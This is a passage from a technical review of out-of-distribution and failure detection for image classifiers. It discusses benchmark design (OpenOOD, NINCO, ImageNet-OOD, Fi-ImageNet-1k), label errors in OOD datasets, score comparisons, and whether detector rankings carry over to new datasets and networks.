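Like a post-hoc detector, ConfidNet has no examples of new classes, so it misses an aeroplane that has the features of a typical dog. Jaeger and colleagues later found that averaging the softmax over dropout samples gave a better AURC than ConfidNet on ordinary CIFAR images, partly because dropout made the classifier more accurate.

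Guérin and colleagues suggest a simpler change for detectors that describe the training data, such as those that draw boxes around the training features. They leave out the training images that the network misclassifies. Their network misclassified 127 of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, and the features of these images often lay far from the rest of their class, which made the boxes much larger. Excluding them makes little sense for OOD detection, because they are ID by definition, but it is the natural choice for failure detection. It raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77% with almost no loss of precision.

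### Training for flatter minima

Another approach changes how the classifier is trained, so that its softmax probabilities separate right answers from wrong ones. Good calibration doesn't guarantee this separation. A classifier that is right 90% of the time and gives every prediction 90% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to rank its predictions.

Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) found in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction* that popular calibration methods often make confidence worse at ranking correct predictions above errors. *Mixup*, which trains on blends of images, reduced the calibration error of a ResNet-110 on CIFAR-10 from 4.1% to 3.0%, but lowered the AUROC for detecting errors from 90.8% to 86.9%. Label smoothing, which trains the network to give the correct class slightly less than 100%, lowered the AUROC to 81.9%. These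 methods mostly reduce confidence on correct and incorrect answers alike, which erases information about which images were hard.

They instead look for *flat minima*. Training adjusts the weights until the loss reaches a low point, and that point is flat if small changes to the weights barely raise the loss. A correct answer becomes wrong only when enough probability moves from the correct class to another class to make the other class more likely. If small changes to the weights rarely cause this, correct answers probably have a wide margin over the alternatives, and therefore high confidence.

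The resulting method, *FMFP*, combines two known techniques. *Sharpness-aware minimisation* finds the small change to the weights that would raise the loss most, then updates the original weights using the gradient at the changed weights. This steers training away from narrow valleys in the loss. *Stochastic weight averaging* averages the weights from many points late in training, and this average tends to lie nearer the middle of a flat region. Zhu and colleagues report that FMFP detected errors better than the best earlier method and also improved calibration.

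The argument for flat minima is incomplete because it explains only why correct answers should be confident. A confident wrong answer could be just as stable when the weights change. Zhu and colleagues report that, in experiments, confidence fell on wrong answers while it held up on correct ones, but the argument doesn't predict this.

The 2024 paper by Zhu and colleagues extends the criticism to OOD detectors, many of which also make it harder to find misclassified images. The energy score shows how this can happen. A picture that could be either of two animals might get the logits (10, 9, 0), and a clear but faint one (4, −4, −5). The log-sum-exp is 10.3 for the first and 4.0 for the second, so a detector using the energy score is more likely to accept the ambiguous picture as in-distribution. The top softmax probabilities are 73% and 99.95%, which rank the second picture as more likely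 to be classified correctly. Ignoring label uncertainty makes a score bad at finding errors, but may also be what makes it good at finding new classes. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) responds by using a separate score for each task.

### Reasons to keep novelty as a target

Finding new classes is useful for more than preventing errors. A team that collects training data wants to know when users start photographing something the classifier has no class for, and a system that keeps learning has to detect when it needs a new class. A failure detector suits this poorly, because it flags the dark photograph of a cat as well as the aeroplane. It also accepts drawings of dogs that the classifier gets right, although the team may want to collect them. This reply limits the fifth view but doesn't refute it, since Jaeger and colleagues ask for failure labels only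 where the stated purpose is to catch a classifier's errors.

Another reply is that a correct answer on a strange input may be luck, so nobody should rely on it. Guérin and colleagues' network was 37.9% accurate on CIFAR-10 images brightened by a factor of 4. If it recognised some of these images and guessed evenly among the ten classes for the rest, it recognised about 31% and guessed another 7% correctly, so nearly a fifth of its right answers were luck. At a factor of 2, the same calculation gives a share of less than 3%.

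Luck of this kind does little harm to a failure-detection test, because nine in ten of the guesses are wrong and a detector still does best by rejecting all the images on which the network guesses. Luck is more serious when it affects a whole set of images. A classifier that recognises dogs by the grass around them will do well on a new collection of dogs in parks, so a detector will score better on that collection by accepting the images. The same classifier may fail on dogs photographed indoors. An OOD detector that flagged the park images as unfamiliar would lose correct answers, but the flag would be justified because the classifier's accuracy on those images had not been established.

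A third objection is that error labels depend on the network. Guérin and colleagues themselves note that a different network has a different scope and therefore a different perfect detector. A benchmark can publish new-class labels once, because they depend only on the list of classes, but error labels must be recomputed for every network and after every retraining. A detector tuned to one network's mistakes also may not suit another network.

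Error labels are usually missing in deployment, because a user who knew the right answers wouldn't need the classifier. OOD labels are missing too, but they are often easier to obtain. A hospital can tell from a scan's file that it came from a new machine, while checking the diagnosis may require a biopsy. The lack of error labels makes a failure detector harder to monitor in use, but it isn't a reason to avoid them in benchmarks, where they already exist.

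Guérin and colleagues also claim that failure detection avoids the ambiguity of "out-of-distribution", but it does so only in part. They ask whether a heavily brightened picture of a dog is still a dog, and nobody can judge the classifier's answer without deciding that. Someone also has to decide which strange images go into the test and how many. Suppose a system accepts 950 of 1,000 pets, with 10 errors among them, and accepts 30% of all images from new classes. Its selective risk is 1.1% on the pets alone, 4.1% if the test adds 100 images from new classes, and 25% if it adds 1,000. The AUROC for separating pets from new classes would be about the same in both mixed tests. Selective risk is closer than AUROC to what a user experiences, but only if the test contains roughly the mixture of images the user will encounter.

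## What the benchmarks count as out-of-distribution

Researchers compare detectors on shared test sets, so every result depends on which images count as out-of-distribution. Some researchers want a detector to flag only new classes, while others want it to flag any change in the images that could make the classifier unreliable.

*COOkeD* (2025) takes the first position and treats every image of a known class as ID, whatever its lighting, style or quality. *ClusterMine* (2025) likewise describes the ideal detector as sensitive to new classes and robust to covariate shift. Zhang and colleagues give two reasons for this. A person sorting pictures into dogs and cars wouldn't call an oddly lit dog unknown. Also, a system usually withholds its answer when the detector flags an image, so flagging blurred dogs wastes whatever ability the classifier has to recognise them.

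*An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) takes the opposite position, that detectors should also catch covariate shift because it can make a network's results unreliable. It reports as a success that its detector, tuned only on images of new classes, also got better at catching adversarial and generated images. Under the first position, flagging a generated picture of a dog would be an error.

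Wang and colleagues describe a case where both kinds of detector would be useful. A car's vision system has learned to recognise other cars in daylight. When it meets a bicycle, it needs to detect that this is a new class. At night the classes may be familiar, but the system will probably recognise them less reliably, and it needs to detect that too. They criticise OOD benchmarks for not specifying which of these changes they are meant to capture.

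Zhang and colleagues' mathematical definition of OOD requires two distributions to have almost no overlap, but in practice they use the list of classes to set the boundary. Paintings of dogs seem to meet the mathematical condition relative to a dataset of photographs, yet Zhang and colleagues count them as ID because "dog" is a known class.

### The standard test suite

Zhang and colleagues looked at more than 100 recent papers and found no consistent choice of OOD datasets. Some papers used images with obvious artefacts, which made detection trivial. The group's suite, OpenOOD v1.5, specifies the datasets for four standard tests.

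| ID dataset | Near-OOD | Far-OOD | OOD images for tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | 1,000 from 20 other Tiny ImageNet classes |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | Same as for CIFAR-10 | Same as for CIFAR-10 |
| ImageNet-200 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | 1,763 from OpenImage-O |
| ImageNet | Same as for ImageNet-200 | Same as for ImageNet-200 | Same as for ImageNet-200 |

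ImageNet-200 is a subset with 200 of the 1,000 classes, for researchers with less computing power.

Earlier researchers often tuned their detectors on the test images. OpenOOD sets aside ID images for tuning (1,000 for the CIFAR tests and 5,000 for ImageNet), along with the OOD images in the table. It also uses different OOD classes for training, tuning and testing. In the first version of OpenOOD, the training outliers shared classes with the test outliers, which turned OOD detection into ordinary supervised classification.

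Every near-OOD group includes a dataset from the same source as the ID images, to limit covariate shift. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, for example, are subsets of the same collection of tiny web images. Far-OOD datasets usually differ from the ID images in style as well as class. *COOkeD* points out that this makes them easier to detect. A high far-OOD score therefore doesn't show whether a detector responded to the new class or the new style.

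### Known classes in unfamiliar styles

OpenOOD's *full-spectrum* setting tests whether detectors ignore covariate shift. It leaves the OOD datasets unchanged but adds three sets of shifted images to the ID side, which the detector must accept:

- ImageNet-C contains ImageNet photographs with 15 kinds of corruption, such as blur and noise, at five levels of severity. OpenOOD uses a sample of 10,000.
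- ImageNet-R contains artistic renditions of 200 ImageNet classes.
- ImageNet-V2 contains a fresh sample of photographs for all 1,000 classes.

The table shows AUROCs for a ResNet-50. GradNorm scores an image by the size of certain gradients in the network, and SHE compares the image's features with a stored template for each class.

| Detector | Standard, near / far | Full-spectrum, near / far |
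|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 76.0 / 85.2 | 60.8 / 72.3 |
| GradNorm | 73.0 / 90.3 | 62.7 / 83.5 |
| SHE | 73.8 / 90.9 | 61.2 / 83.0 |

Most detectors lost more than ten points on near-OOD images. AUROC for the shifted images alone must be lower still, because AUROC is an average over pairs and the full-spectrum figure still includes the ordinary photographs. If the shifted images make up about half of the enlarged ID set, the softmax score separates them from near-OOD images with an AUROC of about 46%, slightly worse than chance.

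MOS, a training method that sorts the classes into a two-level hierarchy, had the smallest drop, from 72.9% to 66.2%. SHE had the best near-OOD result, 69.7%, on a network trained with AugMix, which alters the training images to make them more varied. ASH did best in this setting among the activation-shaping methods compared in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026).

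The classifier also did badly in these tests. Its accuracy fell from 76% on the ordinary ID images to 54% on the enlarged set, so it was wrong about nearly half of the images that the detector had to accept. Anyone using a detector to prevent wrong answers would want many of those images flagged. A low full-spectrum score is therefore clearly a fault only in a detector meant to find new classes.

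### Known objects in the OOD datasets

Researchers who agree that only new classes count as OOD can still mislabel images. They have often treated a whole existing dataset as OOD because its class names don't appear in ImageNet's list, but a photograph labeled "kitchen" may show a toaster, which is an ImageNet class.

Such mistakes limit the scores that even a perfect detector can reach. Suppose a tenth of the images labeled OOD are ordinary images of known classes. A perfect detector accepts 95% of them at the usual threshold, so its FPR95 is 9.5% instead of zero. It also can do no better than chance at ranking them below the other ID images, so its AUROC is 95% instead of 100%.

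In *In or Out?*, Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023) examined 400 images from each of eleven OOD datasets that researchers use with ImageNet. They rejected 38% of the 4,400 images, leaving 2,715. Some of the rejected images may have been unclear rather than containing a known object. The overlap with ImageNet also differs between datasets. *ClusterMine* cites an estimate that almost 60% of Places, a dataset of scenes, overlaps with ImageNet.

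Some overlaps come from the class names. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) reports that one dataset's OOD classes include "pastry dough", although ImageNet has a "dough" class. Another dataset's OOD classes include "basin", whose photographs often look just like those in ImageNet's "lakeside" class.

Bitterwolf and colleagues built a cleaner dataset, NINCO ("No ImageNet Class Objects"). They checked every image and removed those that showed an ImageNet class anywhere or didn't visibly show the intended OOD object. *In or Out?* lists 5,879 remaining images from 64 classes. More than half of the classes are species, and the others include foods, scenes and everyday objects. Bitterwolf and colleagues also supply synthetic images as simple "unit tests" that any detector should pass.

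Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026), in *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, give a rough idea of how much the cleaning matters. They ran 21 post-hoc detectors on the large transformer EVA02-L. The best FPR95 for each of the eleven original datasets averaged 23%, while the best on the combined cleaned images from all eleven was 12%. Part of the difference arises because datasets that lost many images in the cleaning contribute fewer to the combined set.

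The best detector reached an AUROC of 94.6% on Places. If 60% of the Places images had scored like ordinary ID images, its AUROC could not have gone above about 70%. The detector must therefore have given low scores to many scenes that contain known objects, probably because a wide view of a room looks different from a typical ImageNet photograph. The benchmark counts these as correct detections, so a detector scores better by responding to covariate shift.

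### Unknown objects in ImageNet itself

The ID side has the opposite problem. Most large benchmarks take their ID images from ImageNet's validation set of 50,000 photographs, and some of these don't show any of the 1,000 classes. When a project called ReImageNet relabelled the whole set, its annotators left 2,597 images without a class. Rozumnyi and colleagues used these images to build a new OOD dataset in three stages:

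1. Two trained annotators judged each image independently. They had a description written by GPT-5.4, the results of a reverse image search, the original label, the ImageNet classes that looked most similar, and the classes that people most often confuse with the original label.
2. If the two agreed, their verdict was final. To call an image OOD, they had to name the object and find no ImageNet class anywhere in the picture.
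3. If they disagreed, a third annotator joined them, and they excluded the image unless all three could agree.

The annotators accepted 655 images from 522 classes as OOD, including one of a Denison barb, a freshwater fish, that was labelled an electric ray in ImageNet. They found an ImageNet class in 962 others and couldn't decide about the remaining 980. Careful annotators can evidently disagree about whether an image is OOD. In ReImageNet, 474 of the images were marked as definitely showing no ImageNet class, but Rozumnyi and colleagues confirmed only 205 of these and found an ImageNet class in 197.

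The table shows the best results among the 21 detectors on EVA02-L.

| OOD dataset | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| OpenImage-O | 5.8% | 98.8% |
| NINCO | 16.9% | 96.7% |
| ImageNet-OOD | 18.8% | 96.2% |
| SSB-hard | 33.1% | 92.7% |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0% | 84.2% |

Of the seven other supervised networks, only a classifier trained on the features of DINOv3-7B (6.7 billion parameters) had a lower FPR95, and the difference was slight, at 64.4%. With only 655 images, sampling error could shift these figures by up to four points, but the gap to the other datasets is far larger.

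The images are extreme cases, since each one got past the people who originally checked ImageNet's labels. ImageNet's training images probably contain similar mistakes, and a network trained on barbs labelled as electric rays has learned to treat barbs as members of that class. "Out-of-distribution" can mean that an image comes from a new source or that it belongs to a new class, and the two usually go together. In this dataset only the classes are new, since the images come from ImageNet's own validation set. A perfect model of ImageNet's images need not assign them low probability, so the second view, that detection means modelling the distribution of images, gives no reason to expect a detector to flag them.

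Rozumnyi and colleagues also tested eight models that, like CLIP, compare images with words. The best detectors that used only the ImageNet class names accepted 78% of the OOD images on average. Adding negative labels from a general dictionary lowered this only to 75%, probably because the usual selection leaves out close relatives of the known classes. When a language model instead supplied 20 close relatives of each class, the average fell to 59%, and the best of the eight models reached 51%. With the correct names of the OOD objects, the average was 14%. The image features can therefore separate most of these images, and the main difficulty is knowing which words to supply.

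### Changing the class but not the style

NINCO removes known objects, but most of its images come from sources other than ImageNet. A detector might recognise some difference in how people collected the photographs instead of recognising the new class. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky built ImageNet-OOD to reduce this risk. It has 31,807 images from 637 classes, all from the larger ImageNet-21K, which researchers collected in the same way as the standard 1,000 classes. They chose the classes as follows:

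1. They removed the 1,000 known classes and every broader or narrower class in WordNet, the dictionary that organises ImageNet's labels. "Frozen dessert" had to go because it includes ice cream.
2. They removed all living things, because WordNet organises them inconsistently. For example, it doesn't list cattle under "herbivore".
3. They removed classes that a network could treat as unusual members of a known class. A classifier for dogs and vehicles may have learned only to tell animals from vehicles, in which case a cat is arguably a known animal in an unfamiliar form. So they broadened each ImageNet class as far as the other classes allowed, and excluded everything that then fell inside it.
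4. They spent 20 hours inspecting the remaining classes and another six checking individual images. They excluded violas, which people can hardly distinguish from violins, and aqualungs, which appear in nearly every picture of a scuba diver.

Because of the second step, ImageNet-OOD can't test whether a detector would flag an unfamiliar breed or a fish like the Denison barb, even though ImageNet has hundreds of animal classes. Rozumnyi and colleagues also object that its images still come from outside the standard ImageNet set, so a small covariate shift may remain.

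Yang and colleagues tested nine detectors on 13 convolutional networks. The table gives average AUROCs for seven of the detectors. The ID images are ordinary ImageNet photographs in the first two columns of results and artistic renditions from ImageNet-R in the last column. A detector of new classes should accept these renditions.

| Detector | ImageNet against OpenImage-O | ImageNet against ImageNet-OOD | ImageNet-R against ImageNet-OOD |
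|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 84.6 | 79.8 | 48.0 |
| Maximum logit | 87.9 | 80.5 | 40.4 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 79.9 | 38.9 |
| ViM | 88.9 | 79.8 | 35.9 |
| ASH-B | 90.1 | 79.5 | 46.2 |
| Mahalanobis | 76.0 | 64.8 | 37.8 |
| Nearest neighbours | 76.0 | 59.3 | 36.9 |

On OpenImage-O, ViM beats the softmax score by 4.3 points and the maximum logit beats it by 3.3. On ImageNet-OOD, ViM's lead disappears and the maximum logit's shrinks to 0.7. None of the nine detectors beats the softmax score by a full point on ImageNet-OOD, and all nine are worse than it at catching the classifier's errors. Every result in the last column is below 50%, so the detectors are more likely to flag a painting of a known class than a photograph of a new one. The newer detectors do this more than the softmax score does.

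Yang and colleagues conclude that recent detectors respond more to covariate shift than to new classes. The first two columns can't prove this, because OpenImage-O and ImageNet-OOD differ in both classes and style. But Wang and colleagues' results, from a ResNet-50 and other datasets, show the same pattern. Replacing the softmax score with the maximum logit raised the AUROC for separating ordinary ImageNet photographs from the renditions in ImageNet-R from 80.5% to 86.7%, and from the corrupted images in ImageNet-C from 64.6% to 67.9%. For new classes, the AUROC barely changed, going from 80.2% to 80.3% on an easier set and staying at about 75% on a harder one.

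At similar distances from ImageNet, the energy score, ViM and ReAct still detected the renditions in ImageNet-R better than the new classes in ImageNet-OOD, and the difference was statistically significant. Yang and colleagues made this comparison to check whether the renditions were easier to detect simply because they were less like ImageNet images. They used a separate network, trained without labels on other photographs, to measure how far each image was from its nearest ImageNet image, then divided each dataset into 100 groups by distance. The result depends on this measure of distance, which may miss differences that the classifier picks up.

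Yang and colleagues also give an example with a single ImageNet photograph of an ostrich. The classifier recognised the ostrich with almost 100% confidence, and each score ranked the photograph as more familiar than 99% of the ImageNet-OOD images. When they zoomed in on the bird, the classifier still recognised it with 98% confidence, but the photograph's rank fell much further with some scores than with others.

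| Score | ImageNet-OOD images ranked as less familiar than the zoomed ostrich |
|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 95.3% |
| Energy | 83.7% |
| ViM | 61.6% |
| ReAct | 61.4% |

Zooming in didn't change the class or the classifier's answer, so a detector of new classes should not have responded to the zoom. This one picture illustrates the pattern but doesn't show how common it is.

Yang and colleagues also tested the detectors on five ResNet-50s with random weights. They argue that no image should count as ID or OOD for a network that has learned nothing, so a sound detector should perform at chance. The detectors did so on ImageNet-OOD, but they flagged severely blurred images more often than ordinary ones, and very noisy images less often. This is likely because blurring removes edges and noise adds them, which changes the size of the activations even in an untrained network.

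The argument is weaker for detectors such as nearest neighbours, which compare an image with stored features of the training images. Those features carry information about the training images even if the network hasn't learned anything. The test shows that a detector can score above chance on blurred images without any information about classes, so success on them isn't evidence that it can recognise a new class. The test doesn't show that a trained network relies on the same cues.

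Yang and colleagues tested convolutional networks trained only on ImageNet. Newer networks do much better on ImageNet-OOD. EVA02-L reaches an AUROC of 96.2%, far above any of their results, but it was also trained on ImageNet-21K, which includes the ImageNet-OOD classes, so those classes were not new to it.

### What would settle the dispute

The changes a detector should flag depend on its purpose, so no experiment can determine them. A team looking for new classes to add to its classifier doesn't need alarms about blurred photos of classes it already has. A hospital may want an alarm whenever scans come from a new machine, even if they show familiar diseases, until someone has checked the classifier's accuracy on them. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) adds that the risks and the right response can differ even between two covariate shifts. For instance, removing the noise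 may be enough to make a grainy image usable, but it won't help with a painting.

Wang and colleagues propose a measure that doesn't require choosing between the two positions. Their *outlier-aware accuracy* counts an accepted image as a success if the classifier labels it correctly, and a flagged image as a success if the classifier would have mislabelled it. Whether a blurred photo of a dog should be flagged therefore depends on the classifier. Averaged over all thresholds, the measure was 66.1% for the softmax score, 65.8% for the maximum logit and 65.5% for the energy score, so it hardly separates the three.

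If the purpose is clear, researchers can test which detector works best for it, but they need images that change in only one way at a time. The datasets fall roughly into four groups.

| | Familiar style | Unfamiliar style |
|---|---|---|
| Known class | ImageNet test photographs | ImageNet-C, ImageNet-R |
| New class | ImageNet-OOD, Fi-ImageNet-1k | Textures, Places |

A detector of new classes should accept the whole top row and flag the whole bottom row, while a detector of any change should accept only the ImageNet test photographs. Far-OOD tests compare those photographs with images that are new in both class and style. Both kinds of detector should do well on these tests, so the results don't show which kind a detector is. The other two groups are more informative because corrupted or painted images of known classes show whether a detector reacts to style, and new classes in ImageNet's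 own style show whether it reacts to class.

Even with such datasets, someone has to decide how broad a class is. For the classifier of dogs and vehicles, a photograph of a cat could go in either row.

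## Whether a detector's results carry over to new data and new models

Someone who picks a detector from a published ranking will use it on images from sources that no benchmark contains, and probably on a network that the detector's inventors never tried. Choosing this way makes sense only if a high benchmark score predicts good performance on both the new images and the new network. Critics suspect that the rankings depend mostly on which datasets and networks were used in the tests.

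### What theory allows

Lee and Kang say that theory offers no general guarantee, citing *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang, Li, Lu and colleagues, 2022). A rule fitted against one OOD distribution may fail against another.

An example with a single feature shows why. Suppose ID images have values spread evenly between 0 and 2, and OOD images all fall either between 1 and 2 or between 0 and 1. With equal numbers of ID and OOD images, the best rule flags whichever half of the range contains the OOD images. It catches all of them and wrongly flags half of the ID images, so its error rate is 25%. But the ID training data are identical in both cases, so there is no way to tell from them which half to flag. A rule that flags the upper half has an error rate of 25% in one case and 75% in the other. Every other rule also averages 50% over the two cases, the same as random guessing.

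More in-distribution images wouldn't help. Out-of-distribution examples would help only if they came from the correct half, and a detector tuned on examples from the wrong half would do worse than guessing.

Detection becomes learnable if something limits where OOD images can fall. If they always fall below 0 or above 2, a detector can flag everything outside the range of its training images. This rule works wherever in those regions the OOD images fall, and it wrongly flags fewer ID images as the training set grows. In general, learnability requires a single rule that is close to the best for every possible OOD source and can be learned from the training data.

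OOD photographs are hard to detect even if ID and OOD images never overlap. Balestriero and colleagues found that nearly all new ID photographs fall outside the region that the training images enclose, so a part of the space without training images may contain OOD images or new ID images. Nobody can check whether ID images overlap with images from unknown sources, so researchers have to test by experiment whether a detector's results carry over.

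### Holding out a whole dataset

Researchers who fit a detector on OOD images usually test it on other images from the same OOD dataset. The detector then can't succeed by memorising images, but Lee and Kang point out that it can still succeed by learning to recognise the dataset. For example, a detector fitted on half of iNaturalist's wildlife photographs might learn what wildlife photographs look like. It would then do equally well on the other half, but might fail to flag images of textures as OOD.

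They measured this effect by fitting each detector under two protocols. Both use half of the ID test images for fitting and the other half for scoring, and every OOD dataset is also in two halves. With iNaturalist as the target, the protocols work as follows:

- In the *within* protocol, the detector is fitted on one half of iNaturalist and scored on the other half.
- In the *hold-out* protocol, the fit uses halves of the other OOD datasets and nothing from iNaturalist. The scored images are the same as before.

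Each OOD dataset serves as the target in turn, and the results are averaged. Lee and Kang call the difference in AUROC between the protocols the *inflation*. It measures how much the detector gained from having seen the target dataset. Shafaei and colleagues had already tested detectors on unseen sources in 2019, but Lee and Kang also measure how the inflation changes as the fit becomes more flexible.

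To judge whether a fit helps at all, Lee and Kang needed a reference score that nobody had tuned. Their *VarRatio* uses the same distances to the class means as Mahalanobis++ and MahaVar:

S(x) = log min_c d_c(x) − log Var_c[d_c(x)]

A high VarRatio score means that the image looks unfamiliar. Of the two images used earlier to illustrate MahaVar, the first had distances of 5, 10, 10 and 10, and the second had distances of 5, 6, 7 and 6. Their variances are 4.7 and 0.5, so they score 0.06 and 2.3, and the second looks less familiar. Unlike MahaVar, VarRatio has no constant α to tune. Doubling every distance would double the minimum and quadruple the variance, which lowers every score by log 2 and leaves the ranking unchanged.

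VarRatio is also a strong detector. It was compared with Mahalanobis++ on 11 networks trained on ImageNet and six trained on CIFAR-100, and had the higher average AUROC on 16 of the 17.

The table gives AUROC under the two protocols, averaged over networks. The "13 measures" are summaries such as the smallest distance, the energy, and the gap between the top two logits.

| What the detector fits | ImageNet, reported | ImageNet, held out | CIFAR-100, reported | CIFAR-100, held out |
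|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (VarRatio) | 89.13 | 89.13 | 80.84 | 80.84 |
| One constant, on the designated validation set | 89.40 | 89.41 | 80.74 | 80.73 |
| One constant, on the target dataset | 89.91 | 89.39 | 82.28 | 80.75 |
| A linear rule on 13 measures | 92.09 | 90.15 | 85.23 | 80.42 |
| A small network on 13 measures | 93.37 | 89.84 | 87.62 | 79.77 |
| A linear rule on all the features | 98.91 | 91.65 | 94.51 | 74.70 |

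On ImageNet, the linear rule on all the features beats VarRatio by 2.5 points when the target dataset is held out, down from an apparent 9.8 points when it is not. On CIFAR-100, an apparent gain of 13.7 points becomes a loss of 6.1, so users would have done better without fitting. The difference is larger at a fixed threshold, where the rule's FPR95 rises from 5% to 35% on ImageNet and from 26% to 80% on CIFAR-100.

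### Why fitted detectors learn the dataset

Lee and Kang fitted networks with between 13 and about 540,000 parameters on the 13 measures. The reported AUROC rose with more parameters but the held-out AUROC hardly changed, so ordinary overfitting doesn't explain these results well. Whether the detector could tell *which* known class an image was near mattered more. For example, if many of the wildlife photographs resemble one particular ImageNet bird, a linear rule can learn to treat closeness to that bird as a sign that an image is OOD. The rule is useless for textures, and it gives real photographs of the bird higher OOD scores.

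Lee and Kang tested this explanation with the full list of an image's distances to the class means. They kept the distances in class order in one version and sorted them by size in the other, which keeps the same numbers but hides which class each distance belongs to. On ImageNet, the inflation was 8.3 points with the classes visible and 3.1 with them hidden. On CIFAR-100, it was 16.8 and 6.8. The inflation was larger with the classes visible on all 17 networks.

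A formula for linear rules explains the size of the effect. Let Δ_t be the displacement from the average ID image to the average image of OOD dataset t, measured relative to the normal variation within each group. The best rule for that dataset measures images along Δ_t and separates the groups by its full length, ‖Δ_t‖. A rule fitted on other datasets measures along their average displacement instead. If the angle between the two directions is θ, it achieves a separation of only ‖Δ_t‖ cos θ, so the loss is

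‖Δ_t‖ (1 − cos θ).

The cosine averaged 0.91 for inputs that hide the classes and 0.42 for inputs that reveal them. For a displacement of length 2, the formula predicts losses of 0.18 and 1.16, respectively. Across 274 combinations of network and input, predicted and measured losses had a rank correlation of 0.97. A researcher can therefore estimate the inflation of a linear rule from the fitting data alone.

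Tuning a single constant on a designated validation set did not inflate the results. The constant only changes the balance between the smallest distance and the variance, neither of which identifies a class, so tuning it can do little to fit a particular dataset. Tuning it on the target dataset inflated the results by half a point on ImageNet and 1.5 points on CIFAR-100, so the choice of tuning data also matters.

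This exemption partly results from how the test was designed. The ImageNet validation images come from one of the five test datasets, so the other four were unseen even in the reported result. That also makes the practice sound, but the gain is small, since the tuned constant beats VarRatio by 0.3 points on ImageNet and trails it by 0.1 on CIFAR-100.

Lee and Kang fitted detectors to finished networks, so their results don't directly show what happens when outlier exposure retrains the whole network. They also found that the inflation shrank as they added OOD datasets to the hold-out fit, and it was still shrinking when they had added them all. This agrees with Hendrycks and colleagues' finding that the variety of outliers matters. More of the gain might carry over with a much broader collection.

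### One architecture, 56 ways of training it

A detector with no fitted constants can still depend on the network. Krumpl and colleagues isolated the effect of training by using only ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet. Their 56 networks were trained with different methods, such as image augmentation, adversarial training (on images altered to fool the network) and contrastive learning, which pulls the features of related images together. They tested 21 detectors on eight OOD datasets, including handwritten digits and synthetic images.

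The type of OOD data explained 34% of the variation in AUROC. The interaction between network and detector was second at 21%, far more than either explained alone. This means that the advantage of one detector over another changes with the network. When Krumpl and colleagues left out near-OOD data, on which every detector struggles, the interaction's share rose to 33%.

The familiar ImageNet leaders still did well on average. SCALE had the best mean rank, 5.2 out of 21, but its results varied widely between networks. GRAM, a 2020 method, came second with a mean rank of 6.5, and its results were much steadier. Its AUROC averaged only 1.7 points lower on the other networks than on the one trained with the original recipe. So a ranking based on the original ResNet-50 gives some guidance about how detectors perform on average across ResNet-50s, but not much about how they perform on a particular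 one.

A network's accuracy is a poor guide to how well it detects OOD images. Among networks no more accurate than the original (76.2%), accuracy and AUROC had a rank correlation of 0.38. Among more accurate networks, the correlation was −0.08. Krumpl and colleagues describe this as a rise followed by a fall, although the second correlation is close to zero. They suggest that training methods such as Mixup compress the features and narrow the range of the top logits, which makes ID and OOD images overlap more. Li and colleagues found that more accurate ImageNet classifiers were generally better detectors, but those networks also differed in architecture and pretraining.

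### Networks trained on wrong labels

A user's network may also differ from a benchmark's because some of its training labels are wrong. *A noisy elephant in the room* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2024) studied the effect of such errors using small datasets. According to Krumpl and colleagues, it found that detection and accuracy tended to rise and fall together, and suggested this may be because detectors separate OOD images mainly from the ID images that the classifier gets right. Detectors may confuse the ID images it gets wrong with OOD images. A network trained on bad labels makes more mistakes, so its detector would get worse too.

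Krumpl and colleagues tested this explanation on their 56 networks, which were not trained on deliberately wrong labels. The softmax score separated correctly classified ID images from OOD images with an average AUROC of 90.7%, but misclassified ones with only 67.7%. For GRAM, both figures were 89.7%. If these figures stayed constant while accuracy fell from 76% to 60%, the softmax score's overall AUROC would drop by nearly four points and GRAM's would not change. The explanation therefore fits some detectors much better than others. This calculation does not include any effect that wrong labels might have on the features themselves.

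### A convolutional network and a transformer

In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2026) compared a VGG-13, a convolutional network trained from scratch, with a pretrained vision transformer that they fine-tuned. The ID datasets were CIFAR-10, two versions of CIFAR-100, and the 200-class Tiny ImageNet. They sorted the OOD datasets into near, middle and far groups using CLIP's features rather than the usual labels. They judged detectors by AURC and AUGRC and looked for groups of top detectors whose differences were not statistically significant.

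On the VGG-13, the energy score, the maximum logit and NNGuide were among the leaders for near datasets. The leaders for more distant datasets were NNGuide, fDBD and CTM, which compares an image's features with a typical direction for each class. On the transformer, GradNorm and a detector that measures how badly a compressed description of the training features reconstructs a new image's features were the most consistent leaders at every distance.

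Neural collapse may explain the change in ranking. The VGG-13's features for Tiny ImageNet lay close to their class means, so comparing an input's features with those means captured most of what the network had learned. The transformer's features were less collapsed and kept more of the structure from pretraining. But the two networks differed in both architecture and pretraining, so the results don't show which difference caused the change.

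The number of classes also mattered. On CIFAR-10, Monte Carlo dropout made the best result worse for seven of eight OOD datasets. On Tiny ImageNet, it improved the best result for all eight, but only by about 1–3%.

### From ImageNet to a food-sorting machine

Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *ICONIC-444*, tested detectors on images from an industrial sorting machine. The dataset has 3.1 million images of 444 kinds of small object, photographed in free fall against a blue background. Its four classification tasks cover seven almond products, 12 varieties of wheat, 29 seeds and kernels, and 324 foods. Near-OOD images show other foods, and far-OOD images show things like glass and stones. The same machine photographed all of them, so the near-OOD tests involve new classes with very little change of style.

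*OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) introduces three medical benchmarks built from 14 datasets. Each benchmark uses a different classifier: one detects dividing cells in tissue samples, one identifies instruments in videos of gallbladder surgery, and one distinguishes brain scans of people with Alzheimer's disease from those of healthy people.

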